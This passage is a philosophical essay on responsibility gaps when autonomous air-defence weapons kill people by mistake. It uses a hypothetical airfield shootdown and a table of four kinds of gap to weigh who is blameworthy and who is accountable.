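Suppose everyone at the airfield has done what their job required. The supplier disclosed the target profile and its weaknesses. Testers ran the full trial, and a lawyer cleared the version now in use. On a clear night, with a raid likely, the commander read how many wrong attacks to expect and chose the smaller area. The flying club tested its transmitters that afternoon. One of them fails in flight, and the aircraft carrying it strays towards the runway. The gun shoots it down before the operator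 can reach the tower, and both people on board die.

The commander understood the gun and knew that he would have to answer for its effects, so the death is traceable to him. He owes the families and an inquiry an account of his decision. But he deserves blame only if he should have acted differently, which is not the case if the risk was justified and he had kept it as low as he could. The same reasoning applies to the engineer, the tester and the lawyer, so several people are accountable for this death even though none is culpable.

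An inquiry should be slow to conclude that nobody is at fault. Each person's conduct may look proper because the inquiry examined it separately, or because nobody asked whether the radar and the gun worked well together. The conclusion also covers only the first accident, which showed that a transmitter can pass a test and fail hours later. If the ministry leaves the profile and procedures unchanged and the gun kills another pilot in the same way, the ministry can no longer claim that nobody could have expected it.

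Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. Suppose an artillery crew aims correctly at an enemy rocket launcher, but a shell with a hidden flaw falls short and kills two people on a road. The factory met its standard, which allows one shell in 2,000 to fall short. Oimann cites Patrick Taylor Smith and Dan Saxon, who both point out that armed forces have long tolerated such gaps in responsibility. The person who fires an ordinary weapon may not have chosen the target either. Merel Ekelhof, who studied air operations, found that an F-16 pilot using satellite-guided bombs mainly flies to the release point, after other staff have planned the mission and validated the target.

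Autonomy does change what people choose and what they can explain afterward. The artillery crew can tell the families that they were shooting at a launcher. The airfield commander approved a description that the aircraft happened to fit, but he never chose the aircraft itself. He can explain the description if it is a list of sizes and speeds, but if a learned detector gave the aircraft a high score, perhaps no one can say why.

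It is also harder to establish that everyone acted properly with an AI detector than with artillery. Gunners have measured how shells scatter around the aiming point, so they know roughly who is in danger, but a detector's errors may depend on features that nobody thought to test.

None of this excuses a person who would be to blame if the weapon were a howitzer. If the gun's settings stay fixed, autonomy mainly makes it harder to explain the death and check the standard of care. If the gun keeps learning in service, its test results may no longer apply. Anyone who allowed it to keep learning without a good reason is at fault, so these are seldom cases in which everyone acted properly.

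### What a payment settles

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the word "gap" covers several problems with different causes. Some arise without machine learning, since large bureaucracies can also do harm for which no member is to blame. The table applies their four gaps to the airfield, assuming the state pays the families.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at the airfield | What the payment does |
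|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for what they intended, knew or controlled | Everyone has a good excuse | Compensates the families but identifies no wrongdoer |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to those affected | The commander cannot explain the detector's score | Nothing |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their actions to a public body | The ministry relies on a supplier that keeps its methods secret | Nothing, unless the scheme requires published findings |
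| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | Engineers treat the accident as closed | Gives the ministry a financial reason to change the gun |

The payment closes what Taylor calls a remedial gap, the lack of anyone to put the harm right, but it doesn't fully close any of the other four gaps. The strict liability that war torts would create has the same limit. The culpability gap needs no closing if nobody did wrong, because punishing somebody would be unjust, but if there was a wrongdoer, a quick payment may help to hide that person.

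A state has the least excuse for leaving open the gaps in moral and public accountability. To close them, it needs officials who will meet the families, publish the findings and admit what they cannot explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise Simpson and Müller for underestimating these gaps, and the criticism is largely fair. A family can learn from a public failure rate why the state accepted some deaths in advance, but not why the gun attacked their relative's aircraft.

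People want to see someone punished after a serious harm, and John Danaher calls it a retribution gap when there is no suitable person to punish. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing him, warn that this gap can lead people to look for scapegoats. In the airfield case, the operator is the most likely scapegoat.

In 2022 Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome in tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody. Suppose two drones approach the airfield together, one probably armed and the other perhaps carrying blood for a patient, and the operator has a few seconds to decide whether the gun should fire at both. Leaving the decision to a setting chosen beforehand would spare him guilt over a choice that nobody could make well.

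That does benefit the operator, but the people on the ground and the patient still bear the risk. A ministry could also describe a merely careless decision as tragic. In this example, the decision has moved to whoever chose the setting, who had time to consult the hospital. Sparing the operator guilt is a reasonable argument for welcoming a gap, but it doesn't excuse the ministry from explaining the setting.

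### Where the debate stands

Oimann sorts the debate by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can solve them. She finds no agreed answer to any of them, partly because people mean different things by "responsibility gap". In the narrow sense, a gap exists when no individual user is morally responsible for a harm that has already happened. Critics often reply that designers have duties or that governments are liable. Both can be true even when no user is morally responsible, just as a gunmaker's duty to build a safe rifle does not settle whether a soldier should have fired it.

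Recent work has put more weight on what people decide before an attack. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from those to which a person hands over the decision. A commander who sets the gun to attack small, silent aircraft within 1 kilometre extends his will through it. If he told a more capable system only to protect the airfield, he would be handing over much of the decision, and Sparrow's worry would apply again. Hepworth and colleagues distinguish command from control, which also weakens the case for ruling out the commander, since he can remain accountable without controlling every action. Military doctrine can determine who must answer for an attack, but doctrine alone cannot make it fair to blame that person.

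In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect the dispute to an older one about reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have in response to what others do. Nobody is responsible for the two deaths at the airfield if being responsible means being a fair target of resentment, but the commander and several others are if it means having to account for one's decisions. Matthias gave both meanings in the opening paragraph of his article, and philosophers still disagree about which matters more.
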